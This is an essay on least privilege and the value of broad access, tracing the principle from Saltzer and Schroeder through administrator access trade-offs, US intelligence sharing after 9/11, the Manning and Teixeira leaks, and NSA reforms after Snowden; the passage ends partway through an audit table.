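# Least privilege and the usefulness of broad access, from system administrators to AI agents

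## What least privilege asks and why broad access is useful

Least privilege is the rule in computer security that every person and program should have only the access their job requires. Almost nobody in the field disputes it, but organizations that endorse it still grant more access than that, partly because a worker with broad access can deal with problems nobody foresaw, and partly because narrowing access takes time and money. The rule developed around human users and ordinary programs, and it now also applies to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and credentials and choose their own actions toward a goal.

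The standard wording of least privilege comes from two MIT computer scientists, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), whose paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The principle is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of their examples, an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but cannot print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

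Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of privilege less likely and leaves an investigator fewer programs to audit. Their reasons didn't include attacks, but a later restatement in the *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* added them. The addition is reasonable, since Saltzer and Schroeder worried about intruders throughout the paper and pointed out that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

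Another of the eight principles, psychological acceptability, matters nearly as much here. It requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. When it isn't, people work around it. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) describes a report by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US Defense Department. The report found users avoiding the classification system altogether. The military treated drone imagery from Iraq as unclassified and protected it with improvised working practices. Officials underclassified documents to make them easier to carry between meetings.

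### An administrator and a broken server

Suppose an online shop's order server stops at three in the morning. The administrator on call needs permissions to repair it. A permission authorizes one kind of operation on one resource, so reading the server's log files takes one permission and writing to its configuration file takes another. Banks call the same thing an entitlement. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines *privilege* in nearly the same way, as a right of access to an otherwise restricted object or resource.

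She is also a privileged user, someone with more rights to configure and operate systems than ordinary users have. NIST's entry *privileged user* describes such a person as authorized, "and therefore, trusted", to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Privileged user accounts*, these accounts can change system configurations, other accounts' privileges, security settings and event logs. An administrator who can edit the event logs can remove the traces of her own mistakes.

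If the on-call engineer holds her permissions all the time, she has standing access. Under just-in-time access, she would have none of them until she was called. She would then request the permissions the repair needs, and they would expire after, say, two hours. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practice at Google, describes several ways to arrange this. Access can follow the on-call rota, it can come from temporary membership of a group, or the engineer can request it and a colleague can approve. The chapter's example scheme gives nobody permanent access to the most sensitive data.

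Suppose the same server also stores merger papers that only twelve named people may read. Those papers form a compartment, which is information closed to everyone not specifically admitted to it, whatever their clearance. (A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets up to some level.) Saltzer and Schroeder cited the military's "need-to-know" rule as an instance of least privilege, and a compartment applies that rule to a set of documents. The administrator is not one of the twelve, but the permissions that let her repair the disk may well let her read everything on it. The US National Security Agency had this problem with its own administrators.

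The example also shows that the word "job" in the 1975 wording is ambiguous. It could mean her post, which requires a large set of privileges because she repairs many things over a year, or tonight's repair, which requires a small set that she can't list until she has found the fault. Barrett and colleagues aim for the narrower reading, the least privilege for "any given task or action path". This requires permissions that change from hour to hour, and Saltzer and Schroeder had already recognized that the complexity lay in changing permissions. Withdrawing a permission immediately may make the user's work fail partway through, but letting the user finish leaves sensitive data exposed in the meantime.

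### Three reasons for holding more

The administrator's permissions fall into three groups. The first contains permissions she is sure to need. She restarts servers and reads their logs on most nights when she is called, and nobody seriously proposes taking those permissions away.

Others meet a need that is possible but unforeseeable. Tonight the fault is in a neighbouring team's network settings, which she has never touched before and which no list drawn up in advance would have included. Barrett and colleagues concede that in emergency repairs a bad change can happen in endless ways, each with its own remedies, so the steps to reverse it may not exist in any predefined tool. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), by researchers at IBM and the US Defense Department, makes the same observation about intelligence work. An organization trying to understand an event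 has to pool information from several departments, and which information "cannot be predicted in advance". A policy based on the organization chart then either blocks the sharing or grants near-blanket access.

The remaining permissions are left over from earlier work. Two years ago the administrator helped move the billing system, and she can still change invoices. She doesn't need to, and nobody expects that she will. She keeps the permission because finding and removing it would take someone an afternoon, and nobody has set aside the time.

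Counting unused permissions is an unreliable way to measure over-privilege, the holding of permissions that present work does not need. The count can't separate leftover permissions from those that meet unforeseeable needs, because a log may show no use of either. If the administrator needs a permission on average once in five years, at random moments, a 90-day log will show no use of it about 95 percent of the time, and a one-year log about 82 percent of the time. For the billing permission, the figure is 100 percent in both logs. Three months without use is therefore almost no evidence either way, and the company would have to watch for about eight years before the chance of seeing no use of a permission she did need fell to one in five.

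Counting unused permissions can also understate excess access. Barrett and colleagues discuss a program whose only duty is to send a new configuration file to a company's web servers. Engineers often let such a program log in with a general command line, since that route already exists and takes little new code. The same access lets the program shut the servers down permanently or read any data they can read. An audit of unused permissions would not flag this access, because the program uses it every day.

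People also tend to notice access mistakes only when someone has been given too little access. A grant that lacks a permission the task needs stops the work and brings a complaint. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that systems should refuse access by default because people quickly notice a wrongful refusal but may not notice a wrongful permission in normal use. An organization that corrects only the errors it hears about will therefore grant broader access over time, even if nobody decides that it should.

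### The arithmetic of waiting

Whether a permission should stand all the time comes down to a comparison. Standing access is worth having when

expected harm from holding the permission < chance of needing it × cost of waiting for it

with the harm and the chance taken over the same period, say a year. Cheng and colleagues supply the usual way to fill in the left side: the probability of damage times the value of the damage. The probability has to cover the administrator's own typing errors, deliberate misuse, and a thief who has stolen her password.

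The numbers below are invented. The administrator has two permissions, each of which she needs about once in five years. One lets her read the logs of a neighbouring team's server. The other lets her delete records from the customer database, which she would do only if a corrupted record stopped the server from starting. If she lacks either permission when she needs it, she has to wake a colleague for approval, and the shop loses an hour of sales worth $5,000.

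| Invented figures | Read a neighbour's logs | Delete customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage if it happens | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Expected harm from holding it, per year | $50 | $20,000 |
| Chance of needing it in a year | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Cost of waiting | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting, per year | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Better arrangement | Standing access | Access on request |

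She needs the two permissions equally rarely, so a count of unused permissions would treat them alike. By the arithmetic, she should keep one and lose the other, solely because of the damage each could do. Both decisions would stay the same even if the estimated chance of harm were off by a factor of almost twenty, which is reassuring because that chance is the least certain figure. Cheng and colleagues say that all access decisions are guesses, and they want those guesses written down so that people can correct them.

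The cost of waiting is easier to change. If a colleague could approve access within three minutes instead of an hour, waiting for the logs would cost about $50 a year, and standing access would lose its advantage. But if an hour's wait during an outage costs a business more than $100,000, then by the same calculation it is worth granting standing permission even to delete records, unless the possible damage has grown along with the business.

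Waits for access also tend to be longest during the worst emergencies. In October 2021 an outage at Facebook cut off the network routes its engineers needed for repairs and broke many of their internal tools, so the company sent people to the data centers in person. The buildings were designed to be hard to enter and the machines hard to modify. Facebook (2021) reported that it took extra time to activate the secure access procedures before anyone could work on the servers. An approval system that depends on the network it protects can fail along with it, and the harm from waiting then has no obvious limit. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend keeping an override, which lets a user take access without prior approval and lets others review it afterwards. They would restrict it to a small team, monitor every use, and test it regularly.

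The chance of needing the leftover billing permission is zero, so under the formula any harm at all is a reason to remove it. But the formula leaves out the cost of removal. Say the permission carries an expected harm of $50 a year, and an engineer needs $400 worth of time to make sure that nothing depends on it. Removing it takes eight years to pay for itself, so a manager with other work to do will leave it alone, which is defensible for a single permission. Across thousands of permissions the harm adds up, but so does the cost of checking, and removal becomes worthwhile only if tools make each check cheaper.

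The JASON panel took this thinking further than most security writers would. It argued that minimizing risk is "the wrong metric", because the only way to reach zero risk is to stop all operations. It wanted the government to decide how many secrets it could tolerate losing in a year, then widen access until losses reached that level. Cheng and colleagues turned the idea into a design that replaces a plain yes or no with a scale of risk. The system allows low-risk requests, refuses high-risk ones, and allows those in between with precautions such as closer auditing, deducting the extra risk from a budget that each user holds. A user who takes risks and produces good results gets a larger budget. The scheme makes the large assumption that someone can score results fairly.

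Broad access also lets workers find useful things they would not have known to request, a benefit that the arithmetic handles badly. Barrett and colleagues favour giving software engineers wide access to source code, despite some risk, because engineers learn from reading it and fix faults outside their own duties, and because bad code is less likely to go unnoticed when more people read it. An engineer who could not see the code would never have requested it, so the loss would not appear in any record of delays.

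### A rule on paper and a rule in practice

Least privilege is still widely accepted as a stated rule. NIST, in the control *Least Privilege*, directs organizations to allow only the access necessary for assigned tasks. Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, reviewed twelve security textbooks from the preceding decade and found that nearly all of them recognized the principle, usually by name. But Smith judged that the companion principle, ease of use, was "honored more in the breach than in the observance". The profession kept the restriction and largely dropped the principle that was supposed to make restrictions bearable, which may be part of why people evade them.

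Survival as measured practice is a harder test, because it requires that the permissions people hold stay close to those their work turns out to need, and that someone has checked. A gap between the two is not necessarily a failure. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles were not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". They treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble and said the designer should either account for the violation or show that it is unimportant. An administrator's wide access is within the spirit of the 1975 paper if her company has examined it and decided to keep it, but not if she has it because nobody looked.

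Three questions run through the following cases, four about human workers and four about AI agents. The first is whether broad access was needed or merely easier to provide. An absence of log entries can't settle this, so the best evidence comes from removing access and seeing how often people ask for it back. Overrides also provide evidence of need. Barrett and colleagues treat repeated overrides for the same task as a sign that it needs a proper, safer route.

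Narrowing access takes engineering time and makes people wait for approval. It also leads them to invent workarounds, which seldom appear in budgets.

Barrett and colleagues give a reason to doubt that reforms last by themselves. A classic precaution is to give each engineer two computers, one for email and the web and a locked-down one for touching live systems. In their experience, users end up wanting the same features on both, the second set is expensive to maintain, and the incentive to maintain it fades once management turns its attention elsewhere. Overrides can also become routine, with engineers using them every day and reviewers approving whatever they see.

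## American intelligence sharing, from September 11 to the Teixeira leak

American intelligence agencies have failed both by withholding information and by giving too many people access to it. Before September 11, 2001, officials kept information about two of the hijackers from investigators who could have used it. After the attacks, the agencies opened their networks to many more people. An Army analyst in 2010 and an Air National Guard technician in 2022 and 2023 leaked secrets in bulk, using access their superiors had given them.

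### Two hijackers and an unsent message

The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan body that investigated the attacks, described the earlier failure in its final report (2004). In January 2000 the CIA tracked several suspected al-Qaeda members to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. One was Khalid al-Mihdhar, and the CIA had a copy of his passport with an American visa in it. An FBI employee on loan to the CIA drafted a message telling the FBI about the visa. A CIA officer held it back, and the Commission found no evidence that the FBI received the information.

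In March the CIA learned that Mihdhar's companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles two months earlier. Mihdhar had been on the same plane. The CIA did not tell the FBI about the flight either, and it put neither man on the government's watchlist. They settled in San Diego under their own names. Mihdhar later went abroad, obtained a new visa and came back in July 2001 without difficulty.

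Meanwhile FBI agents in New York were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which had killed 17 American sailors. In June 2001 an analyst from FBI headquarters and another from the CIA showed the agents photographs taken in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa but didn't mention it, and later told the Commission that CIA analysts had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had relevant reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. She held them back too, because they were marked as off limits to criminal investigators without approval from a Justice Department office.

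In late August another FBI employee working at the CIA connected the information on Mihdhar and Hazmi, and both men went onto the watchlist. The headquarters analyst asked the New York office to find Mihdhar. When one of the Cole agents asked to join the search, the analyst refused, citing "the wall", a set of procedures that separated intelligence investigations from criminal ones. The office assigned the search to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had thirty days to act. That agent was still looking on September 11, when Mihdhar and Hazmi boarded the plane that hit the Pentagon.

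Better sharing might have prevented the attacks, but nobody can be sure. The Commission thought that investigators starting in late August would have needed both luck and skill to find the two men in time. It also thought that the FBI could have held them on immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, which could have derailed the plot. An earlier start would have improved the odds, and the CIA had known about the visa for about twenty months.

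The Commission's own findings give a reason not to blame compartments for this. It concluded that everyone involved in the August exchange was confused about the rules. The Cole case already covered a search for Mihdhar, and the NSA had agreed to let the criminal agents have its reports, so the criminal agent who asked to join the search could lawfully have joined. No rule required the CIA to withhold the message about the visa. If people failed to share information because they misread the rules, clearer guidance would have been a better remedy than wider access.

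That is right about the individual decisions, but it doesn't explain why people kept misreading the rules in the same direction. The most likely reason is that only sharing too much could hurt them, so they read a rule strictly when they were unsure of it. The Commission found that an official who shared information risked criminal, civil and internal penalties and could expect "few rewards for sharing information". The House Committee on Government Reform reprinted that passage in *Too Many Secrets* (2005), the record of an August 2004 hearing. At the same hearing, Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, testified that people who classify too much mostly want to avoid mistakes with personal and national consequences.

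The usual correction for too little access also failed. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice quickly when they were wrongly refused access, as an administrator does when she can't restart a server. But an FBI agent who has never heard of Mihdhar's visa doesn't know that anything was withheld. Intelligence agencies therefore hear about leaks but not about information they wrongly withheld, and if they correct only the leaks, access narrows over time.

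Still, the objection limits what the case can prove. A few identifiable investigators needed a few identifiable documents. This supports a duty to pass such documents on, and perhaps letting investigators search across agencies, but it is a much weaker argument for giving hundreds of thousands of people standing access to everything.

### From need to know to need to share

The slogan for the reform was in use before the Commission reported. NSA's *New IPT* (2004), an internal memo of March 1, 2004, announced a team to plan the sharing of raw data, analysts' knowledge and finished reports. It quoted the agency's director and deputy director: "It is not about the need to know, but rather the need to share." The team was to test the idea against imagined world events, list the gaps in the agency's tools and policies, and deliver a plan by late August. (The memo is public because Edward Snowden,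 an NSA contractor, later copied it.)

In July the Commission explained the slogan. A need-to-know rule assumes that someone can say in advance who will need a piece of information, and that the danger of disclosure outweighs the benefit of wider use. The Commission thought these Cold War assumptions no longer applied. Christopher Shays, the Republican congressman who chaired the August hearing, agreed. He argued that agencies facing a stateless and adaptable enemy could not decide beforehand who should see one piece of an emerging picture.

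Dutch Ruppersberger, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told the same hearing that the government should give secrets to fewer people, and called it absurd to have hundreds of thousands of people "wandering around with secrets". He and Shays both wanted the government to have fewer secrets, so their positions were closer than they sound. Officials had classified more than 14 million documents in 2003, and estimates of how much classified material deserved no protection ran from 10 to 90 percent. If most of it were declassified, agencies could share it freely and guard the rest more closely. John Tierney, another Democrat, doubted that an administration that was classifying more each year would do its part. Sharing without declassifying would mean more people reading the same secrets, which is roughly what the agencies went on to do.

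The fullest official argument for wider sharing came in 2005 from the WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed after American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Its chapter *Information sharing* objected to the word "sharing" because it suggests that the agency which collects information owns it. The commission held that information belongs to the government as a whole and that officials hold it in trust. In reviewing the intelligence on Iraq, it had found that early doubts about Curveball, an informant whose false account of mobile weapons laboratories helped make the case for war, never circulated widely among analysts.

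The commissioners counted more than 100 initiatives that the agencies had started since September 2001 to improve sharing. A member of the council in charge of the government-wide effort called its first product a "plan to make a plan". Progress was sporadic, because the collecting agencies still controlled access and nobody held them accountable for withholding information.

Unlike the slogans, the chapter took the danger of leaks seriously. The commissioners warned that a single compromise could kill an informant or ruin a collection system that had cost billions of dollars and taken more than a decade to build, and that adding many users to a network with weak access controls would make such a compromise more likely. They recommended making one official responsible for both sharing and security. They thought the existing separate chains of command left small disputes unresolved and sent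 large ones to senior managers who had no time for them.

In 2009 the Director of National Intelligence turned part of this into policy. Intelligence Community Directive 501 gave agencies a "responsibility to provide" and told them to make their holdings discoverable, so that an analyst could learn that a report existed and then ask to read it. Investigators can't request reports they have never heard of, and discovery addresses this problem with less risk than open access. President Obama's executive order on classification, signed in December 2009, still required a need to know for access, alongside a clearance and a signed secrecy agreement. However, the networks the government had built did little to enforce the need-to-know requirement.

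### Putting a price on each look

The JASON scientists, whose case for accepting some losses the previous section described, proposed a more radical scheme. The Washington Times (2004) reported their complaint that the classification system had no "knob" for adjusting the trade-off between security and operational needs. A person either had the clearance or didn't, even in wartime. The panel found the process too slow to be practical for clearing large numbers of troops. Police, firefighters and medical crews were worse off. After 2001 they might be the first to meet an attack, but their access to national intelligence had historically been "near zero", according to a passage quoted in Reason's *Open-Source National Security*.

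JASON proposed to judge each act of access by its own risk, whereas the existing system graded each document by the harm its disclosure could do. For example, showing a document once to a cleared person on a secure terminal is less risky than handing the same person a paper copy. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007), an IBM study that tried to develop the idea, describes JASON's plan as having three phases. An agency would first measure risk, then cap the risk it would accept on any one document, and finally charge people for each access in tokens that stood for units of expected harm. The agency would set the total risk it ran by deciding how many tokens to issue.

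In an invented example, one token stands for one dollar of expected damage, and disclosure of a particular document would do $1 million of harm. If viewing it once on a secure screen carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of disclosure, each viewing uses 10 tokens. If a paper copy carries a 1 in 5,000 chance, printing uses 200. An analyst with 3,000 tokens a month can view 300 such documents or print 15. In a crisis the agency can double everyone's allowance for a week, which is the kind of adjustment JASON wanted, and then lower it again without revising anyone's clearance.

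JASON suggested handing tokens down through the hierarchy and granting extra ones on request, and mentioned a market as a possibility. Molloy and colleagues designed such a market, in which an analyst who runs short bids for tokens from colleagues who value them less, or settles for a form of access that takes fewer tokens, such as a screen view. In their simulations, the market produced more benefit for a given amount of risk than fixed allowances or conventional clearance rules did. The result depends heavily on their assumptions, including that workers are rational and that someone can estimate the benefit of an access within reasonable bounds. An intelligence analyst often can't estimate the benefit of seeing a document before reading it.

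Molloy and colleagues also list objections to their proposal. Workers might hoard tokens and leave colleagues unable to work, and a foreign intelligence service might give its spy money to buy more. Critics also say that nobody can measure the risks. Molloy and colleagues reply that a fixed supply of tokens at least limits how much access a bad guess can let through. The reply is partly right, but if the prices are wrong by a factor of a hundred, a limit of 10,000 tokens is a poor guide to the possible loss in dollars or lives.

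William Leonard, who then ran the government's Information Security Oversight Office, broadly accepted JASON's criticism. But he distinguished sharply between the battlefield and the Washington bureaucracy, and pointed out that changes since September 11 already let agencies share secrets in an emergency with people who had no clearance. Secrecy News noted that JASON had not considered how classification serves the agencies' own political and bureaucratic interests, or who would resist the change. The Mihdhar case shows why that matters, since the Cole agents would gladly have spent a month's tokens on the visa report but could have done so only if the CIA had offered it.

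No agency is publicly known to have tried JASON's scheme of running staff on token budgets. The NSA worked on a related idea, which *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* describes as weighing operational need against security risk at each request, with the balance shifting as conditions change. Two NSA researchers, Gregory and Loscocco, reported in *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls* that commonly deployed computer systems could not reliably support it, although they thought existing technology could be adapted. Five years after JASON reported, McGraw (2009), in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, was still presenting the concept with a list of challenges. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control*, set out a way to divide an organization's tolerance for risk among its users, for which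 IBM applied for a patent. Researchers have lately returned to priced access for AI agents.

### What Manning could reach

Chelsea Manning, a 21-year-old Army intelligence analyst with a top-secret clearance, arrived in Iraq in late 2009. Most of what she leaked came from SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information classified up to Secret, which hundreds of thousands of people could use. From her desk she could reach the military's incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, assessments of the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and a database of State Department cables. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, more than 250,000 cables and several hundred thousand incident reports.

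The cables were on a military network because of the reforms after September 11. The State Department had built a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy so that other agencies could search its reporting without asking for it. The department relied on each agency to supervise its own users. Manning told her court-martial in 2013 that an officer had e-mailed her section a link to the cables in December 2009 and instructed the analysts to use them in their work.

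Some breadth was therefore useful to an analyst of militias in Baghdad, who might well need a cable from Tehran or Damascus. The first cable that Manning leaked concerned a banking dispute in Iceland. Nobody thought her job required it, but sorting a quarter of a million cables by likely reader would have taken far more work than opening the whole database. The 9/11 Commission described a need to search widely, which did not justify letting one analyst copy the entire collection onto a disc.

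JASON's tokens would have separated the two. At the invented prices above, 250,000 documents would require 2.5 million tokens even at the screen rate, or about 69 years of an analyst's allowance. Many cables were routine, and if the average one were a hundredth as sensitive, the total would fall to about eight months' allowance, which is still slow enough for someone to notice.

The harm was smaller than officials first feared. Robert Carr, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's review of the leak, testified at Manning's sentencing that the review had found no specific case of anyone killed because of the leak. Diplomats reported that some foreign contacts had become less willing to talk, a real loss but hard to measure.

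The State Department disconnected its database from SIPRNet in November 2010. It continued to send cables directly to agencies that it judged to need them, but an analyst in the field now depended on someone else's guess about what would be relevant. This brought back, on a smaller scale, the problem that the Commission had described.

To limit copying, the Air Force ordered its people in December 2010 to stop using removable media on SIPRNet machines. In the order, which *Wired* obtained, the Air Force acknowledged that users would have trouble moving data for operational needs and that missions could slow down. The ban affected deployed units most, because their machines often had poor connections or none, and a disc was the easiest way to move a file between them. Pentagon officials Teresa Takai and Thomas Ferguson told a Senate committee that by March 2011 the department had disabled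 writing to removable media on about 88 percent of its SIPRNet machines. The rest could still write to removable media for operational reasons, under controls such as designated kiosks that took two people to operate.

That 12 percent is the closest the Manning case comes to measuring need. Far more machines could write to a disc before the leak, but when commanders had to justify the ability, they did so for about one machine in eight. The figure is imperfect because some units probably gave up asking and put up with the delay.

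### What Teixeira could reach

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, an Air National Guard unit on Cape Cod. He did not analyze intelligence, but his work gave him an account on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the Pentagon's top-secret network. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he posted classified information on Discord, a chat platform popular with video-game players. MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* says he exposed hundreds of military and intelligence documents.

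In December 2023, the Air Force inspector general blamed the leak partly on staff treating access to a classified system as proof that a person needed to know what was on it. Defense One (2023) quotes the inspector general's finding that computer specialists need system access to do maintenance but "do not require access to intelligence content or products". This is the same problem that the previous section described for administrators, but Teixeira hardly needed an administrator's powers. The inspector general found that anyone on the night shift could have opened intelligence sites and printed large amounts of material unobserved, because the unit had no controls on print jobs and sometimes left people alone for hours.

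His superiors had also deliberately widened his access. In an effort called "know your why", they encouraged maintenance staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand why the network mattered. The motive was reasonable, since people tend to maintain a system better when they know what depends on it. But the inspector general judged that the briefings contained more secret material than this purpose required and made colleagues less sure when to challenge someone who was reading intelligence. A general account of the unit's work would have motivated the technicians about as well.

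Supervisors saw Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop. They later caught him reading it again, but he kept his access. CBS News reports that several members of his unit withheld some of what they knew because they feared that security officials would "overreact". The inspector general believed that a full report from any of them would probably have led to restrictions on his access and ended the leak several months earlier. As in 2001, people had an incentive to withhold what they knew, though this time their silence protected a colleague's access rather than the information itself.

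A JASON-style token budget would have been less effective against Teixeira than against Manning. Several hundred documents over more than a year is a lower rate than the 300 a month that the hypothetical analyst's budget allowed. A content allowance of zero would have stopped Teixeira. This is ordinary least privilege for a technician, who can repair the system but cannot read the reports on it.

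The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, and removed the wing's commander. It also reassigned the intelligence mission of Teixeira's group to other units, which still had it in December 2023. Losing the mission was the largest operational setback, and it fell on analysts who had leaked nothing. CNN reported that within days of the leak becoming known, the Pentagon cut the list of officials who received its daily intelligence briefings. That summer Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered tighter supervision of the secure rooms where staff handle such material and set up an office to watch for insider threats.

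Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence, and a court-martial in March 2025 added a dishonorable discharge. It is much less clear what became of the access reforms in 2025 and 2026. The department can easily announce discipline and new offices, but these don't show whether fewer people have access. Without knowing how many maintenance staff can still open intelligence reports, compared with 2022, nobody outside the department can tell whether these units now enforce the need-to-know rule or still fail to.

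### Which restrictions lasted

If access swung back after every reform, the limits that followed each leak should have worn away, and one clearly did. The Pentagon banned USB drives in November 2008 after a worm spread through its networks. Units with poor connections had relied on the drives, and in February 2010 the Pentagon began allowing them again under certain conditions. Three months later the Army arrested Manning, who had copied files onto discs, and by the end of the year the services were again banning removable media.

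The later restriction seems to have held better, probably because units that could show a need had an approved way around it. Manning had copied files to discs, whereas Teixeira typed out what he read and later took printed documents home to photograph. His methods are what one would expect if copying had become hard and printing had stayed easy, but this is weak evidence because he may never have tried to copy a file.

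The wider access granted after September 11 has also lasted where it addressed the failure most directly. Congress lowered the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators in October 2001, an appeals court upheld the change in 2002, and Congress made it permanent in 2006. Manning's and Teixeira's leaks did not lead the government to rebuild the wall, and gave it no reason to, because neither had anything to do with FBI agents sharing information with the CIA.

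The number of people with access has changed less than the slogans about it. By the Director of National Intelligence's annual counts, about 5.1 million people were eligible for a security clearance in October 2013, a few months after Snowden's leak. That number fell to about 4.1 million by 2016 and was about 4.2 million in 2019. Most of the reduction therefore lasted at least three years, but the total was still far above the hundreds of thousands that Ruppersberger had called absurd.

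In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos", a return to the language of 2004. It directed agencies to give designated officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and to review whether they were classifying too much. The access provisions do not cover classified material, so they do not undo the limits that followed the Manning and Teixeira leaks.

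## Administrators at the NSA after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish secret documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had copied from the NSA's networks. Snowden had worked as a system administrator for most of the time he was collecting them. The NSA responded with 40 security measures, two of which aimed to reduce the number of people with access like his. Three years later, Defense Department auditors found that the number had grown.

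### What an administrator can reach

A system administrator keeps other people's computers working. The job includes creating accounts, installing updates, making backups, moving files to new machines and finding out why something has stopped. Nearly all of this requires rights over things that belong to someone else. A backup program has to read every file it copies. An update may replace the software that controls who can open which files, so anyone who can install updates can also change who has access.

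Some of this access is avoidable. If an organization encrypts its files and gives the keys to another office, an administrator can move and back up the files without being able to read them. But a search tool can't index documents it can't decrypt, and if the keys become unavailable during an outage, nobody can open the files.

The fullest official account of Snowden's access is the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). In March 2012 Snowden moved to Hawaii to work as an administrator under one of Dell's NSA contracts. His work included moving large numbers of files between internal servers so that other employees could use them. That June he installed a security update that crashed a group of servers and cut several NSA sites off from the network. Saltzer and Schroeder had accidents like this in mind when they argued for least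 privilege.

The following month he began downloading files in bulk with wget and DownThemAll, two programs that automate downloads. Both were already on the NSA's classified networks because administrators had legitimate uses for them. Snowden wrote short scripts to generate lists of page addresses, and the programs copied whatever was on the NSA's internal pages and other agencies' classified pages. According to the committee, none of his methods required advanced computer skills.

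Snowden used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal network drives, which in the committee's view went beyond what his job required. He also persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials, which let him read things his own account could not open. Narrower permissions would have kept him out of the drives, but they would not have stopped colleagues from sharing their passwords with him.

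The size of the theft is in dispute. The committee says Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents. Snowden replied, in a post that appears in Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* (2016), that the figure seemed to come from HEARTBEAT, a system he had built with explicit authorization from two levels of management. Techdirt argued that he had handled 1.5 million documents in his work but had not taken all of them. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers, so its review doesn't settle the matter.

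The dispute shows how hard it was to tell theft from Snowden's ordinary work. In 2012 another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was far fuller than most people's and asked him about it, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The committee later described automatic detection of malicious use of tools like wget as a relatively simple change. It was probably harder than that, because an alarm that went off whenever someone copied thousands of files would have gone off whenever Snowden did his job. The committee's other suggestions look stronger. It wanted the NSA to disable removable media on the machines of staff who didn't need it for work, and to require two people for each transfer.

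### The plan to replace administrators

In August 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 percent, though "not fast enough". The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013) reports that he wanted to reduce the number of people with access to secrets by automating much of the administrators' work.

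A rough calculation shows the appeal of cutting administrators. The House committee expected repairing the damage from Snowden's leak to cost the government billions of dollars. Suppose that such a leak costs only $1 billion, and that a group of 1,000 administrators produces one every ten years. The expected harm is then $100 million a year, or $100,000 per administrator, which is comparable to a salary. On those assumptions, removing 900 of them would save $90 million a year in expected harm alone.

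The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the NSA couldn't replace 90 percent of its system administrators with automation. In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) asked whether any administrator believed that 90 percent of the job could be automated, or that automating it would improve security. He argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them, that an agency with so many computers would need thousands of these people, and that some would leak.

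Schneier was too dismissive of automation, which can take over routine jobs such as installing the same update on a thousand servers. But the program needs rights over all thousand servers, and anyone who can edit it effectively has those rights too. The calculation above assumes that each of the remaining 100 administrators is no more dangerous than before. If each could reach ten times as much, the plan might save much less than $90 million.

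Alexander's plan also worked against another NSA reform, requiring two people for sensitive work. If 1,000 administrators each spend ten hours a week on tasks that now need a second person, the agency needs 10,000 more hours of labor a week, or about 250 full-time staff. An agency can pursue both reforms only if automation first removes a lot of work.

The NSA has not publicly reported making the 90 percent cut, and the available evidence suggests it did not. The auditors found that the number of privileged users was still rising in 2016. That group includes people besides system administrators, so the number of administrators could in principle have fallen while the total rose. Congress evidently still thought there were too many administrators in Tier 3, apparently the most powerful grade, because it directed the Director of National Intelligence to try to reduce their number.

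### What the auditors examined

The NSA called its 40 measures "Secure the Net", and Alexander's office wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. Congress then asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The auditors worked from January to July 2016 and visited four sites, including the NSA's headquarters and its data center in Utah. Their report was *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

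They chose to examine seven of the 40 measures because those seven posed a higher risk to the network's security, so the findings can't be generalized to the other 33.

| Measure | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model of system administration | Effective | Levels of access depend on assigned tasks |
| Assessment of administrator numbers | Effective | The NSA removed privileged access from users who did not require it |
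| Two-person control of machine rooms | Partly implemented | Unlocked server racks and no guidance on managing keys |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly implemented | Some high-risk users left out |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Incomplete coverage |
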